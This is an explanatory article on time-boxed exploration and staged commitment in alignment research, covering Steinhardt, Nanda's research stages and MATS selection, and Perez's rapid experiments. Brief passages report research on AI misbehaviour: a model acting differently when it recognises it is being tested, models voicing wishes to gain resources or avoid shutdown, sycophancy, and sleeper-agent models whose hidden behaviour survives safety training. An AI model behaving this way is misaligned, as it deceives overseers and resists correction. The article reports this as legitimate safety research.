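# Time-boxed exploration and staged commitment in empirical alignment research

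## What time-boxed exploration and staged commitment mean

Time-boxed exploration means investigating an idea for a short period, fixed in advance, and then deciding whether to continue. Under staged commitment, a project receives more time, people or computing power only after its early results justify it. Both are common advice in empirical alignment research, which uses experiments to find out how AI systems behave and how to make them behave as people intend.

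The advice exists because, at the start of most research projects, nobody knows whether the question is a good one. The effect under study may not exist, or it may be impossible to study with the available tools. *Designing Research Projects*, a page in the handbook of the research group LamaLab, calls it a paradox that people have to make the most important decisions about a project when they know least about it. A poor choice can also go unnoticed for a long time. In *Research as a Stochastic Decision Process* (2018), the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt recalled spending months on different approaches to a problem before he saw that they were all failing for the same reason, though he had the data to see this within the first couple of weeks.

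### The terms, and an invented project

A time-box is a period of work whose length researchers fix in advance and which ends in a decision. They make that decision at a checkpoint, a planned moment when they continue, pivot (switch to another approach or question) or stop. A sprint is a single time-boxed stretch of research that lasts from a day to about two weeks.

Suppose two researchers suspect that a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, gives less careful medical answers to people who write like doctors. They allow themselves one week and a small, freely available model. Before they start, they write down that they will continue if the answers differ clearly across 200 pairs of questions, where the two questions in each pair vary only in how expert the writer sounds. This is de-risking, which means running the smallest experiment that could show an idea will fail.

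At Friday's checkpoint, the researchers have found no difference. But while reading the answers, they noticed that the model seems to drop its warnings when the writer sounds rushed. They pivot to that question and take a second week. This time a gap appears on the first day and remains after they reword the prompts twice. They now have signs of life, which are early results that suggest a direction will work but don't prove it. They ask for three months, a third colleague and access to a much larger model, and they set the next checkpoint six weeks ahead. If the second sprint had also failed, they would have spent ten working days in total.

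Scheduled reviews help because people rarely stop of their own accord to ask whether they should be doing something else. Neel Nanda, who leads the interpretability team at Google DeepMind, writes in *My Research Process* (2025) that a better idea is often easy to find, but by default nothing prompts a researcher to look for one. He recommends a short review every day and a longer one every week, with written goals for the project (months), its current part (weeks) and the immediate objective (days). He also warns against switching too often, because somebody who constantly changes direction without exploring anything properly learns nothing.

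Staged commitment can apply to people as well as projects. MATS, a fellowship programme, pairs new alignment researchers with mentors for about three months and may then offer an extension.

### Nanda's four stages

Much of the current teaching relies on Nanda's *How I Think About My Research Process* (2025), which divides a project into ideation, exploration, understanding and distillation. Nanda wrote it for mechanistic interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings to explain its behaviour.

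During ideation, the researcher chooses a problem. This can take a long search, or no time if a mentor provides one, and Nanda advises beginners to rely on a mentor for their first project or two. The next stage, exploration, aims to gain information. The researcher has a topic but no precise hypothesis, and may be asking a question as broad as what changes inside a language model when a developer trains it to chat. Nanda recommends that researchers at this stage run many experiments, plot the data in different ways, and keep asking whether they are learning enough per unit of time.

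The understanding stage begins once the researcher can write down a hypothesis and has some idea of what evidence would count for or against it. Nanda's example is the hypothesis that chat models store a summary of the user's message at the marker that closes the user's turn. Researchers then try to convince themselves that the hypothesis is true or false, using simple comparison methods, checking for bugs and looking for other explanations. In the distillation stage, they compress the findings into a few claims and build a case that would persuade a sceptical outsider. This takes stronger evidence than convincing themselves, and writing up often exposes missing experiments, so a project may go back a stage or two.

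Nanda thinks junior researchers often feel stuck early in a project because they believe they are testing hypotheses when they are still exploring. They expect a clear goal and an obvious next step, and when they have neither, they conclude that something has gone wrong. Nanda regards their confusion as normal and argues that they need a stock of standard experiments to try until something interesting turns up.

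The distinction also explains why time-boxing is mainly useful for exploration. A hypothesis test ends naturally because the evidence eventually favours one answer, whereas a researcher who is exploring can always make another plot. A deadline forces exploration to stop, but it may also lead the researcher to accept the first plausible explanation. Nanda warns against this haste. He advises researchers to look for unexplained anomalies before they leave exploration, and to give most of their credence to an explanation they have not thought of yet.

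The model is based on the experience of one supervisor, Nanda, who had overseen more than 20 papers by then. He offers the four stages as a method that has worked for him and others, not as the definitive one.

### Why fast feedback matters

Nanda defines a feedback loop as the process from having an idea for an experiment to seeing its results. Researchers usually start confused, and each result shapes the next question, so they cannot run all the experiments in parallel. The length of a loop therefore limits how much they can learn before a checkpoint. In two weeks, a researcher working ten eight-hour days could run up to 480 ten-minute experiments, but only four three-day training runs. A decision based on four runs would be close to a guess.

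Interpretability research, which studies the insides of language models, often has short feedback loops. One common tool is the steering vector, a direction that researchers add to or subtract from a model's internal activity to change its behaviour. They can usually compute one from a few dozen contrasting prompts, without training anything, and see the effect within minutes. Nanda says short loops are one of the big advantages of interpretability over other machine-learning research, and suggests shortening them further by trying code on the smallest possible model first.

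Other work in the same field is slower. A sparse autoencoder splits a model's internal activity into many rarely active components, in the hope that each has a meaning, and researchers must train it before they can learn anything from it. Nanda accepts that some of this delay is unavoidable. Researchers can still train on less data, or set up early tests that reveal a failure before the full run ends. These shortcuts help only if the small version resembles the large one. Bau Lab's *Finding a Good Research Question*, a course text from Northeastern University, tells students to look for the smallest model in which a phenomenon still appears, but cautions that a mechanism found in only one tiny model may not be a general discovery.

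Conceptual work fits the practice least well. Steinhardt suggests quick ways to check a theoretical claim before trying to prove it, such as looking for a counterexample, trying a simplified case, or running a simulation. Any of these may refute a conjecture in an afternoon. They help less when a researcher is still looking for the right concept and has no claim to test. Nanda wrote his four stages for empirical sciences with short feedback loops, and says only that they "possibly" extend further.

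### Feedback about the right thing

A project can produce quick results about something unimportant. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, addresses this problem with two more terms. A North Star is the real goal a project serves, usually one that nobody can measure directly today. (Nanda's essay on the four stages uses the phrase more loosely, for the aim of each stage.) A proxy task is a task or prediction that researchers can test today and whose success would count as progress toward the North Star. The team tests a proxy task by imagining success at it and asking whether that would change their minds about how close the North Star is. If it would not, the project needs a different task.

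The team illustrates its approach with an audit at Anthropic. When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour fell to 0%. The model had become better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass. Anthropic's researchers subtracted a steering vector for test awareness, and the rate rose to roughly 8%. The North Star here is a trustworthy judgement of how a model will behave once people are using it. Researchers can work towards it now by trying to make the model act as though nobody were testing it, and they can measure the result.

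For projects that start from curiosity, the Google DeepMind team recommends beginning in a setting that is likely to be useful, time-boxing the exploration (its own limit is two weeks), and then finding a proxy task to check whether the insight holds up. The first commenter on the team's post disagrees with the reasoning behind this, arguing that it is nearly impossible to say in advance how the most important breakthroughs will pay off, and that Newton or Darwin could not have done so. This objection is more about how researchers justify a direction than how long they spend on it. It applies much more to checkpoints where researchers must show a route to a practical goal than to those where they need only show that they are still learning.

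### Where the practice comes from

Steinhardt's essay predates Nanda's by more than six years and contains much of the reasoning. It treats research as a game of many rounds, in which each action takes time and returns uncertain information. His central rule is to start with the task that gives the most information per unit of time.

A project might need two tasks to succeed, one that takes 30 minutes and has a 90% chance of success, and one that takes four hours and has a 40% chance. If the short task comes first and fails, the researcher can skip the long one, which saves 0.1 × 240 = 24 minutes on average. Starting with the long task saves 0.6 × 30 = 18 minutes on average, so the short task should come first. This assumes that a failure shows only at the end of a task. Steinhardt's second method assumes that it may show at any moment, with a constant chance per minute. A task of length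 *T* with success probability *p* then has a failure rate of λ = ln(1/*p*)/*T*, and the researcher starts with the task that has the highest rate. The rate is about 0.21 per hour for the short task and 0.23 for the long one, so the long task should now come first. Steinhardt says that both assumptions are probably somewhat wrong and that real estimates are much rougher than these.

Steinhardt expects a larger gain from de-risking every part of a project before carrying out any of it. For example, someone who plans to build a large dataset and train a model on it can first download a few thousand examples and read some by hand. Steinhardt reports that he made little progress for over a year before adopting this approach and then finished a project every four months on average, though he adds that other changes contributed.

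Steinhardt's essay sets no sprint length or decision date. He points out that one failed experiment may cover only 0.1% of the ways to carry out an idea, so the researcher has to find out why it failed before ruling the idea out. Reporting at a checkpoint only that something did not work would not meet this standard.

Michael Bernstein teaches the weekly rhythm in *Vectoring in Research*, a lecture for Stanford's introductory research course, CS 197. Students list the open questions in their project, rank them, and pick the most critical one, which should be small enough to answer in about a week. Each week the team reports its result and names the next question. One of his examples starts with the hunch that ordinary people do much of the trolling online when something provokes them. Narrowing this to the comments on one news site would still be far too broad for a week, but asking whether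 people troll more when they are angry is closer to the right size. Bernstein's course covers computer science in general, and he traces his ideas about speed to rapid prototyping in design. The lecture is still on the schedule of Stanford University's *CS 197 · Fall 2026*, along with eight weekly progress reports.

Courses closer to alignment now teach similar habits. In an interpretability course at Northeastern University (2026), teams pitched a project in week one, brought their first plots in week two and gave updates nearly every week until the final paper was due in April. According to the course text, they should worry if the first few hours of exploration reveal nothing inside the model. The MIT student group MAIA spends part of the last session of its eight-week reading group on exploration, hypothesis-testing and distillation, and recommends Steinhardt's essay on its *Week 8* page.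 Unlike the Northeastern students, the reading group's members are advised but not required to work this way, because the group assigns nothing outside its meetings.

These teachers do not all favour quitting a project quickly. In *Velocity in Research*, a second CS 197 lecture, Bernstein says that nearly every project has a "swamp", a long stretch in which the model performs badly or the engineering keeps breaking. Students typically pivot after a week in it, convinced that they have found a fatal flaw, but he warns them that the next project will have a swamp too. He would rather they spent the week trying many variations that take little effort. Even if every variation fails, he considers it a good week because the students have learned so much from the failures.

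## Neel Nanda's training scheme, from two-hour checks to a twelve-week project

Nanda advises beginners to drop a project after one sprint unless it seems truly promising, which is nearly the opposite of Bernstein's advice to students to expect a long bad stretch and work through it. The rule comes from Nanda's guide for aspiring mechanistic interpretability researchers, last updated in September 2025. The guide lays out a series of increasingly long commitments, with limits on how long to continue when nothing is working. Nanda selects the people he supervises at MATS in much the same way. About 32 candidates go through a five-week trial, and about eight of them continue to a twelve-week project.

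### The ladder

Beginners first spend at most a month of full-time work, around 200 hours, on the basics (longer in calendar time if they study part-time). They brush up their linear algebra, program a small language model from scratch, and learn a few standard techniques well enough to code them. Nanda sets a limit because nobody feels they have finished the basics, and academically minded people in particular tend to read papers for months before they write any code.

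Beginners spend the next two to four weeks on throwaway projects of one to five days each. Nanda tells them they can repeat a published result and extend it slightly, or play with something odd, rather than look for the best possible project. He suggests, for example, taking language models that the researcher Bartosz Cywiński trained to hide a secret word and trying as many methods as possible to uncover it. Someone who has read a model's answers for two hours without learning anything should switch to another method, such as examining its internal activity. After two or three dead ends, Nanda says, it is fine to pick another problem, so a beginner could reasonably abandon a project after four to six hours.

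A limit this short only suits work with short feedback loops. Nanda thinks someone exploring should produce a new plot every few minutes, and he steers beginners away from projects that need a lot of computing power. Before any experiment longer than 30 minutes, he wants them to consider whether a faster method would give them as much information.

After a few weeks, the learner gradually moves to sprints of one or two weeks, choosing problems more carefully and writing up whatever goes well. The limits also get longer.

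| Step | Length | Change approach | Change project | Post-mortem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basics | At most a month | No rule | No rule | None |
| Throwaway projects | 1–5 days each, for 2–4 weeks | After 2 hours without learning anything | After two or three dead ends | At least an hour |
| Sprints | 1–2 weeks each | After 5 hours without learning anything new | Seriously consider it after 2 days without learning anything new; otherwise, by default, when the sprint ends | An hour or two, before the decision |

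Every limit depends on whether the researcher is still learning, so a run of failed experiments need not end a project. Nanda is therefore closer to Bernstein than he first appears, since a student who tries ten variations in the swamp and learns why each one fails could continue under Nanda's hourly and daily rules. The two differ at the end of the sprint, when Nanda's student needs a good reason to stay with the project. For people who are stuck and tempted to quit too early, Nanda suggests setting a five-minute timer and listing whatever they are curious about, or returning to the raw material by reading the model's answers and changing the prompt.

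The post-mortems are meant to get some value out of abandoned projects. After a throwaway project, the researcher spends at least an hour reviewing what they tried, what worked, where they went wrong and what they would do differently. After a sprint, they also consider which research skills improved. Nanda recommends writing down the reasons for an experiment when choosing it and checking later whether they were right. He also has people keep one long list of everything strange they notice, so that an abandoned sprint can supply the idea for a later one.

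The steps are ordered by how quickly people get feedback on each skill. Somebody who writes a faulty experiment can find out within minutes or hours. Learning when to abandon a project takes weeks, and learning to come up with good ideas takes months. Nanda therefore has beginners practise running and interpreting experiments first, while borrowing ideas from papers or a mentor.

### Why beginners should pivot by default

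If good ideas take months of practice, a beginner's first few will probably be poor. Nanda expects early projects to fail often, and he worries that people will get stuck on one because they can't bear to give it up.

Some invented numbers show how much a default can matter. Suppose one in five of a beginner's ideas deserves a long project. Someone who spends ten weeks on their first idea has a 20% chance of having picked a good one. Someone who spends those weeks on five two-week sprints, each on a different idea, has a 1 − 0.8⁵ = 67% chance of trying at least one good idea. But a good idea may not look good after two weeks. If a sprint reveals only half of the good ideas, the chance of finding one falls to 1 − 0.9⁵ = 41%. That is still about twice 20%, but the beginner now discards half of the good ideas they try, and one found in the fifth sprint has had only two weeks of work. The argument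 for sprints is therefore strongest for people whose ideas are mostly bad and whose experiments are fast. It weakens as their ideas improve, which fits Nanda's expectation that they will eventually move to longer projects.

Nanda also distrusts a beginner's enthusiasm. Experienced researchers with good judgement often feel conviction about a direction, but novices can easily imitate that conviction, and in his experience they tend to acquire it well before they learn to doubt a bad idea. He doesn't want them to suppress it entirely, because pursuing an idea that seems certain to be brilliant and finding out it's wrong can be a good lesson once or twice, especially in a project of a few days. He is just as wary of exciting results, and checks them more carefully because most true findings are dull and a fair number of false ones are exciting.

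A project continues past the sprint if it feels truly promising, but Nanda thinks novices lack the judgement to tell. A beginner with too much conviction could invoke this exception every time. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda and his team ask for a proxy task to validate the results of exploration, but he sets beginners no such test at the end of a sprint. Mentors can supply the missing judgement, and Nanda ranks pressing his MATS scholars to pivot among the most valuable things he does for them. People working alone have less to go on. When they choose a project, Nanda has them ask how surprised they would be if a month's work turned up nothing interesting. They could at least write down the answer and compare it with what the first sprint produced.

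*My Failed AI Safety Research Projects (Q1/Q2 2025)* describes short independent projects that BorisTheBrave (2025), a newcomer, tried in several areas of AI safety during a sabbatical. Some produced useful output, while others "failed fast". According to a commenter, one was a submission to Nanda's MATS stream. Other readers objected to the word "failed" for results that still showed something, so BorisTheBrave called the next instalment *My Minor AI Safety Research Projects (Q3 2025)*. By then BorisTheBrave was in MATS, working with Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, on a setting for testing ways to control AI systems.

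One reader of the second post thought these small projects were mainly useful for improving general machine-learning skills, and saw no direct link to any threat from AI. That is close to what Nanda intends for throwaway practice, though it would be a serious objection to finished research. One person's path into MATS can't show whether the short projects helped, and BorisTheBrave began them months before Nanda's September update.

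### The same steps as an entrance exam

A MATS stream is a group of fellows who work with one or a few mentors. For the round that opened in August 2025, Nanda asked applicants to his stream to spend about 12 hours, and no more than 20, on an interpretability problem of their choice. Studying beforehand did not count towards the limit, and applicants got up to two extra hours to write a summary. He then invited the best 32 or so to a paid five-week online programme, which he calls the exploration phase. For the first three weeks, participants worked part-time, learning, trying projects of several days with one another and finding a partner. In the last two weeks, they worked full-time in pairs on a research sprint.

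Admission to the next phase depended largely on the sprint. About eight people went on to twelve weeks in Berkeley, where each pair wrote a paper and met Nanda for an hour and a half a week. Afterwards, fellows often take an optional extension of three to twelve months to finish the paper and sometimes publish a second.

At 40 hours a week, a participant's commitment grows from 12–20 hours to 80 in the sprint and 480 in the main project. Nanda's commitment also grows, from reading a short summary to supervising each pair regularly for three months. At each step, he bases his decision on a longer sample of the work he is selecting for.

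Nanda says his ideal application teaches him something new. The applicant states a hypothesis, gathers evidence for and against it, and explains both clearly. He looks for scepticism and good choices as well as technical skill, and pays little attention to credentials. He also encourages applicants to use AI models for coding and writing, to see how well they would do research with the tools they would have. MATS forbids applicants to use language models for any part of an application unless a particular test or form allows it.

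Most other streams choose people differently. *My experience applying to MATS 6.0* quotes a comment in which Nanda stressed that the process described in the post was not his. For the cohort starting in January 2027, MATS centrally tests applicants to its empirical track on research taste and technical skill, including a coding assessment of three to five hours. Those who pass apply to particular streams, whose mentors often add interviews or work tests.

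MATS's admissions data give some reason to prefer a longer trial. In an analysis of three successive cohorts (MATS, 2026), the information in applications explained only 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in mentors' later ratings. Scores on a standard coding test predicted who would be admitted but had almost no relation to how mentors later rated them. The true relation may be stronger, because mentors rate only admitted fellows and the weakest coders are therefore missing from the data. The figures still suggest that applications miss much of what mentors value, but they don't show that a two-week sprint reveals it. Nanda's selection runs in parallel to the central process, and MATS left his stream out of its comparisons between streams.

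### The 2026 rounds

Nanda used a sprint for admissions well before he published these rules. MATS reported that in the winter of 2023–24 his scholars took a month-long remote course that ended in a research sprint, and that the results helped decide who would continue.

The structure barely changed in the next round after August 2025. Ha (2025), in *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!*, announced the same five-week online phase for about 32 people, from 2 February to 6 March, and the same twelve-week phase for about eight, from 1 June to 21 August. The wait between the two phases grew from about nine weeks to twelve. Successful candidates therefore have more time to arrange a move, but also more time to continue a sprint project or let it stall.

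Nanda judges the sprints, so his interests matter more in this process than the dates do. *Neel Nanda*, the MATS page for his winter 2027 stream, describes a pragmatic approach that starts from what the field needs before very capable AI arrives and then picks problems that researchers can study on today's models. Fellows may look inside a model or use simpler methods, such as reading and editing the reasoning it writes before answering. Most of this approach was already in place by August 2025, when Nanda told applicants that he had become fairly pessimistic about completely reverse-engineering models. He was open to any application that showed strong research skill, but more excited by those that matched his interests.

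According to MATS's *Arthur Conmy*, Conmy, a former MATS fellow who works at Anthropic, will now interview participants in Nanda's sprint whom Nanda cannot take. Their two weeks of work can then count with a second mentor, whose taste may differ from Nanda's. Conmy highly values fast execution because he finds it easier to steer a project than to teach someone to work quickly from scratch.

### What happened to the participants

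Nanda reports that by August 2025 he had mentored 50 junior researchers over three years and supervised more than 30 MATS papers, and he counted 15 top conference papers in total. He said that all his recent scholars had published their main project as joint first authors at one of the three leading machine-learning conferences. He also reported that seven former scholars were doing interpretability research at leading AI companies and two led teams at the UK government's AI Security Institute. Five of the eight people he took for summer 2025 had started with very little experience in the field.

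People who took part only in the exploration phase are at least as important for judging the scheme, since they make up about three-quarters of each group. In the summer 2025 round, five of them found other MATS mentors through it, and Nanda helped eight to ten write papers based on their sprint projects. If about 24 people did not advance, at least a third of them turned two weeks' work into a paper. Some of the five who found mentors may also have written papers, and Nanda doesn't say how many of the papers were published. He also reports that the median participant rates the exploration phase as 1.5 to 2.5 times as valuable as what they would otherwise have done.

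We can't tell from these figures how much the scheme itself contributed, because there is no comparison group. Even if the five weeks taught nobody anything, Nanda would still have chosen about 32 people by setting them a small research problem, watched them work, and kept the best quarter. People selected this way would probably publish more than most newcomers wherever they went. They would also have an experienced supervisor for three months, which could account for many of the papers whether or not a sprint came first. The self-ratings can't replace a comparison group, because they rely on participants' guesses about how the weeks would have gone otherwise.

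Data from MATS come a little closer to a real comparison. MATS's *Did the special-advance pathways add value?* traced 23 of Nanda's trainees who were also in its central admissions system for summer 2026. Thirteen of them (57%) were ranked by at least one stream as people it would like to take, compared with 19% of everyone who reached the mentor stage of the empirical track. Those 13 included eight of the 14 trainees whose central scores had been too low to pass.

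The figures could mean that Nanda's process finds good researchers whom the central scoring misses, but they could also largely reflect his own choices. "At least one stream" may include his, and he takes about eight people, which could account for most of the 13. The groups are also so small that the 95% confidence interval for the 14 with low scores runs from 33% to 79%. MATS ran the analysis in May 2026, before any mentor had rated the new fellows' work, so it could not show whether those eight did well.

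A fairer test would compare the people just above and just below Nanda's cut-off, who should be nearly equal in ability when the sprint ends. If those who narrowly got in were publishing much more two years later, some of the difference could be credited to the twelve-week project. Each round has eight places, so he would need to combine several years of results. The test would not measure the value of the sprint, since both groups would have done one.

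### Who bears the cost

Staged commitment keeps a mentor from spending three months on people who turn out to be a poor match, but it takes time from the candidates who are turned away. In each round, around 24 people spend five weeks on the trial, three of those weeks part-time, and don't advance. Together they spend about 120 weeks, compared with the 96 weeks that the eight who continue spend on their main projects. Whether the arrangement is worthwhile overall therefore depends heavily on what the rejected candidates gain from the trial.

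Nanda has tried to make every step useful in itself. He regards the application task as a fairly realistic taste of research, and some unsuccessful applicants have told him that it persuaded them to pursue a research career. He suggests that people learn more about whether the field suits them from a weekend on a small project than from a lot of reading. Participants in all phases receive a stipend. An older version of MATS's *Frequently Asked Questions* promised one even to those he rejected after the training phase, and encouraged them to try again.

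Nanda acknowledges that the application takes a long time and that people with full-time jobs may struggle to fit in the exploration phase. Most events take place between 5 and 8 pm in the UK, which is the middle of the night in much of Asia. The programme has little structure because one mentor cannot closely guide more than 30 people, and Nanda says this works very well for some and poorly for others. Participants are generally friendly and have to form teams, but he says knowing the odds of moving on can be very stressful. One forum commenter had heard an earlier round described as "particularly cutthroat" because most people did not move on.

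### Does an entrance sprint reward safe results?

The stress may also affect the research. On the ladder, someone whose sprint fails loses a week or two and tries again. The MATS stream has only one sprint per round, and a candidate who fails it can miss out on a place. A sensible candidate might therefore choose a question that is sure to produce presentable results by the end of the second week.

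Whether a safe project is a good choice depends on what the other pairs do. Suppose 16 pairs compete for four places, and one chooses a safe project that always gives a solid result. The other 15 choose risky projects that produce either a brilliant result or nothing. If 30% of risky projects succeed, the rivals will produce four or five brilliant results on average, usually enough to fill every place, and the safe pair will lose. If only 10% succeed, there will be one or two brilliant results, and the safe pair will probably get in. A contest for the top quarter can therefore favour risky projects when they have a reasonable chance of working. But a project that needs six weeks to show anything loses in both cases, so the pressure towards quick results is more certain than the pressure towards safe ones.

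Nanda's criteria reduce this pressure somewhat. He would much rather read a well-analysed negative result than a weakly supported positive one, so a pair whose idea fails can still do well by explaining why. The three weeks of preparation also let candidates test several ideas quickly before the sprint that counts. However, he is delighted by applications that surprise him with something new, and a surprising result after two weeks has had very little checking. Choosing the most striking of 16 projects will tend to favour those that were lucky or contain an undiscovered mistake, which is also why Nanda tells beginners to distrust exciting findings. He relies on his own scepticism to catch such cases when he reads the reports, and some that he misses can be discovered during the following twelve weeks. Pairs with slower ideas who were cut in November don't get that extra time.

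## Ethan Perez's one-day experiments and two-page proposals

Ethan Perez, who leads a safety research team at Anthropic, often decides after about a day whether an idea deserves more work, while Nanda's candidates have two weeks to show what they can do with one. Perez described his method in *How I select alignment research projects*, a 2024 interview with Mikita Balesni, who tests models for scheming at Apollo Research, and Henry Sleight, a fellow Perez was supervising. Perez mostly studies how models behave rather than what happens inside them, so his first experiment can be as small as a few messages to a chatbot.

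### Starting from a problem or from a result

Perez chooses projects in two ways. Working top-down, he picks a problem and looks for an approach that would make progress on it. Working bottom-up, he notices that a technique seems to work, or that a model does something interesting, and pursues it before fully working out which problem it could help solve.

One of Perez's small bottom-up projects was about situational awareness, which includes whether a model knows that people are training or testing it. He thought of a question that might get a revealing answer, tried it on some models, and saw enough to continue. He knew other researchers cared about the topic, but he had not ranked it against other problems or spent half a day reading about it. He finds it hard to discuss whether such tests matter until there is a concrete one to look at.

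Many projects mix the two approaches. Perez had a top-down reason for working on adversarial robustness, which means making models hard to manipulate into breaking their rules. He expected such manipulation would soon cause serious harm as models became more capable. But he had no first-principles argument for how to prevent it, so his team let early results guide the choice between training the model to resist, having a separate monitor watch it, and using its internal activity.

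Perez thinks working bottom-up is most useful when a field has many easy questions that nobody has tried to answer. Around the time of GPT-3, few alignment researchers were studying language models. A day or two of experiments showed him that a model could learn from written feedback in its prompt, which encouraged him to develop a training method based on such feedback. He expects a similar opportunity whenever a clearly more capable model appears. He thinks researchers should plan more once other people have answered the easy questions, or when developers must solve a particular safety problem before they can safely build the next model.

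Perez still believes alignment researchers underrate the bottom-up approach. He has seen many newcomers spend a month reading about alignment, find a good critique of every idea, and conclude they need another one to three months to decide what to do. He would rather they took a plausible idea and spent an hour training a model to test it. But he thinks a purely bottom-up approach probably works less well for junior researchers unless a mentor gives them a good direction or checks the one they have chosen.

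### From a day's work to a full project

Perez has his collaborators start with the version of an idea that takes the least work. They send 10 to 100 messages to various models and rewrite the prompt as they notice mistakes, then add a few examples of the behaviour they want. If this is not enough, they can generate many answers and keep the best one. Next they try training a model on examples. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good answers, is generally the last resort because it is slow and needs complicated code.

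After about a day of experiments, Perez writes a short document with the results, the motivation and his reasons for thinking the work is relevant. He sends it to people inside and outside Anthropic, and their comments help him decide whether to continue. He also writes two-page proposals that describe a problem, a possible solution and the experiments he would run. Some of the people he asks for comments have views on AI safety that he respects, and others know how hard the experiments would be.

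The next step can be a week of de-risking. Perez suggests that a junior researcher whose proposal interests other people could explicitly pause their current project for a week to test the new idea, then decide whether to commit to it full-time. He doesn't treat these steps as fixed, and a very strong early result can make some of them unnecessary.

This path brings in other people's judgement much earlier than Nanda's ladder does. Someone who has just spent a day on an idea will find it hard to notice that it is unimportant, and a colleague can read the two-page proposal in ten minutes. The researcher can also easily ignore the colleague's opinion, since nobody has to approve the next week of work.

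### Perez's warning signs

Perez becomes wary when an experiment takes more than a day from start to result, because researchers can no longer run it overnight and use the result the next morning. He regards more than a week as a definite problem. A month of preparation before the first experiment is another warning sign.

In a 12-week project, researchers who take a week to go from an idea to a result can act on only 12 results, one after another. If the first experiment takes a month to prepare, a third of the project is over before they get a result.

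These limits have exceptions. Perez suggests that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, may have been worth a large amount of initial work. He guesses that it took skilled employees at OpenAI many months of combined effort. When an experiment would take that much work, his default is to look for a simpler one that would provide similar information.

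Colleagues who read a proposal sometimes tell Perez that the project would not matter much even if it were extremely successful. This is his other main warning sign, and he considers it the most useful feedback at that stage. He singles out people at Redwood Research as good at giving it.

### Why a slow project needs a rival

Even a project that avoids all these problems can waste months. Perez describes a common trap in which researchers keep making some progress and have plenty left to try, but never get a clear result. If they ask whether another week would be useful, the answer is usually yes. He advises them to ask instead whether they would achieve more by spending that week on their best alternative. This also makes stopping emotionally easier, because they are moving to something more exciting rather than admitting failure.

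Perez's comparison gives researchers a reason to leave a project only when they know of something better, so it works poorly for people who have stopped looking for alternatives. Nanda instead has beginners drop a project by default when the sprint ends.

Perez mostly advises junior researchers against running two projects at once, although he has done it himself and it would give them an alternative ready. His reason is that every project takes a fixed amount of time for reading, meetings and keeping track of the code. He estimates that newcomers who spend 20 hours a week on their first project produce almost nothing, and that at 30 hours they have about ten productive hours. He thinks the benefits of extra hours grow even faster above 60, when a researcher has the entire code base in mind.

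By his first two figures, a newcomer who works 40 hours on one project has about 20 productive hours, while one who splits the week evenly between two projects has almost none. If an experienced researcher needs only five hours a week to keep up with each project, spending 32 hours on one and eight on another leaves 30 productive hours, compared with 35 on a single project. It may be worth losing those five hours to have a second option. A newcomer can get some of the same benefit from talking to people about other directions and drafting a proposal, which Perez says takes little extra effort each week.

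### The weekend that changed a project

Perez used such a comparison while building tests of whether models would say they wanted power or express other undesirable traits. He wrote some questions by hand and sent them to Surge, a company whose workers then wrote many more. Each round took about a week, and some tests were harder to write than he had expected. He spent about 20% of his time on this work while concentrating on another project, which had produced some results.

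One Friday, Perez told his collaborators that he would get language models to write the tests over the weekend. He began generating questions the next day and had a batch of working tests by Sunday night. The prototype looked so much more promising than his main project that the decision to switch was easy.

Perez tried another method because he was frustrated that the task was harder than it needed to be, not because he had reached a scheduled checkpoint. The attempt would have taken at most two days, but it led him to switch main projects. He might not have looked for a faster method without the slow rounds, so his part-time work on the tests was useful even though he replaced most of the process.

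Perez and his colleagues published the work in December 2022 as *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*. They generated 154 sets of test questions, and the crowd workers who checked them agreed with 90–100% of the labels. At one set a week, the earlier process would have taken about three years, although Perez could have ordered several sets at once. Larger models were more likely to repeat a user's opinion (known as sycophancy) and expressed a stronger desire to acquire resources and preserve their goals. With more reinforcement learning from human feedback, models stated stronger political views and a greater desire to avoid being shut down. The tests measured what models say in answer to written questions, which may differ from how they act.

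Perez had learned a similar lesson as an intern at DeepMind. He wanted hard questions whose answers nobody knew, so that he could test methods for supervising AI on them. He searched through large collections of Google queries, but most were too factual, and his filtering methods became increasingly complicated. A colleague then asked whether he had tried generating questions with a language model, and sent him some excellent ones right after the meeting. The team changed direction that week and eventually wrote a paper on red teaming, in which one model searches for questions that make another misbehave.

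These stories show how quickly a good prototype can settle a decision, but not how often a weekend's work produces one. Perez told them when the interviewers asked about moments that had changed a project, so he had no reason to mention weekends that produced nothing useful. His method could still be good even if most weekends were like that, since each attempt takes so little time.

### When thinking comes before experiments

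Perez has changed his mind about how much to read before starting a project. He once spent a month reading before choosing one, then decided that most papers had little to do with his work and largely stopped reading them. By 2024 he thought it depended on the topic. He would spend about a day checking whether earlier research was relevant, and read more if it was. He expected a newcomer to need considerably more reading for attacks on image models, which academics had studied for years.

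Quick experiments also help less when researchers are unsure what is worth demonstrating. In a 2023 proposal, Perez and colleagues at Anthropic argued for building "model organisms" of misalignment, models that demonstrate a dangerous failure under controlled conditions. They wrote that there was almost no strong evidence about AI systems that deceive their trainers or operators. But researchers have to decide which failure to demonstrate before they can build a model organism, and they cannot decide that by testing a model.

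Evan Hubinger, who worked on this problem with Perez, spent a week just thinking about which failures the team should demonstrate. This helped lead to the sleeper agents project, in which the team built models with hidden bad behaviour and found that standard safety training sometimes failed to remove it. For a demonstration meant to influence policy, Perez suggests asking people who know policymakers well what those policymakers would find interesting.

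### A trial week for new fellows

MATS now includes a short project trial for fellows who work with Perez. He is one of 11 mentors in a joint stream, and MATS's *Anthropic* describes an opening session where the mentors pitch projects. Fellows can also pitch their own. They then have about a week to de-risk and try out projects before submitting their preferences, and receive assignments from the second week on. The stream looks for people who can run many experiments quickly.

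This arrangement resembles the week of de-risking that Perez recommended in 2024, except that fellows can compare several projects before they commit to any. It also gives newcomers a direction that an experienced researcher already considers worthwhile. Once fellows commit, they usually discuss their results every week. In *Tips On Empirical Research Slides*, Chua and Hughes advise on presenting results clearly at such meetings, based on their work under Perez and Owain Evans.

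### Would someone else have done the work anyway?

One reader of Perez's interview commented that they would not cite him as an example of someone who chooses good projects. The commenter summarised his method as starting with whatever seems quick and easy while following what other people are talking about. They expected this to produce publications and attention but almost no counterfactual impact, the difference a project makes compared with what would have happened without it. If a project is easy and fashionable, somebody else will probably do something similar.

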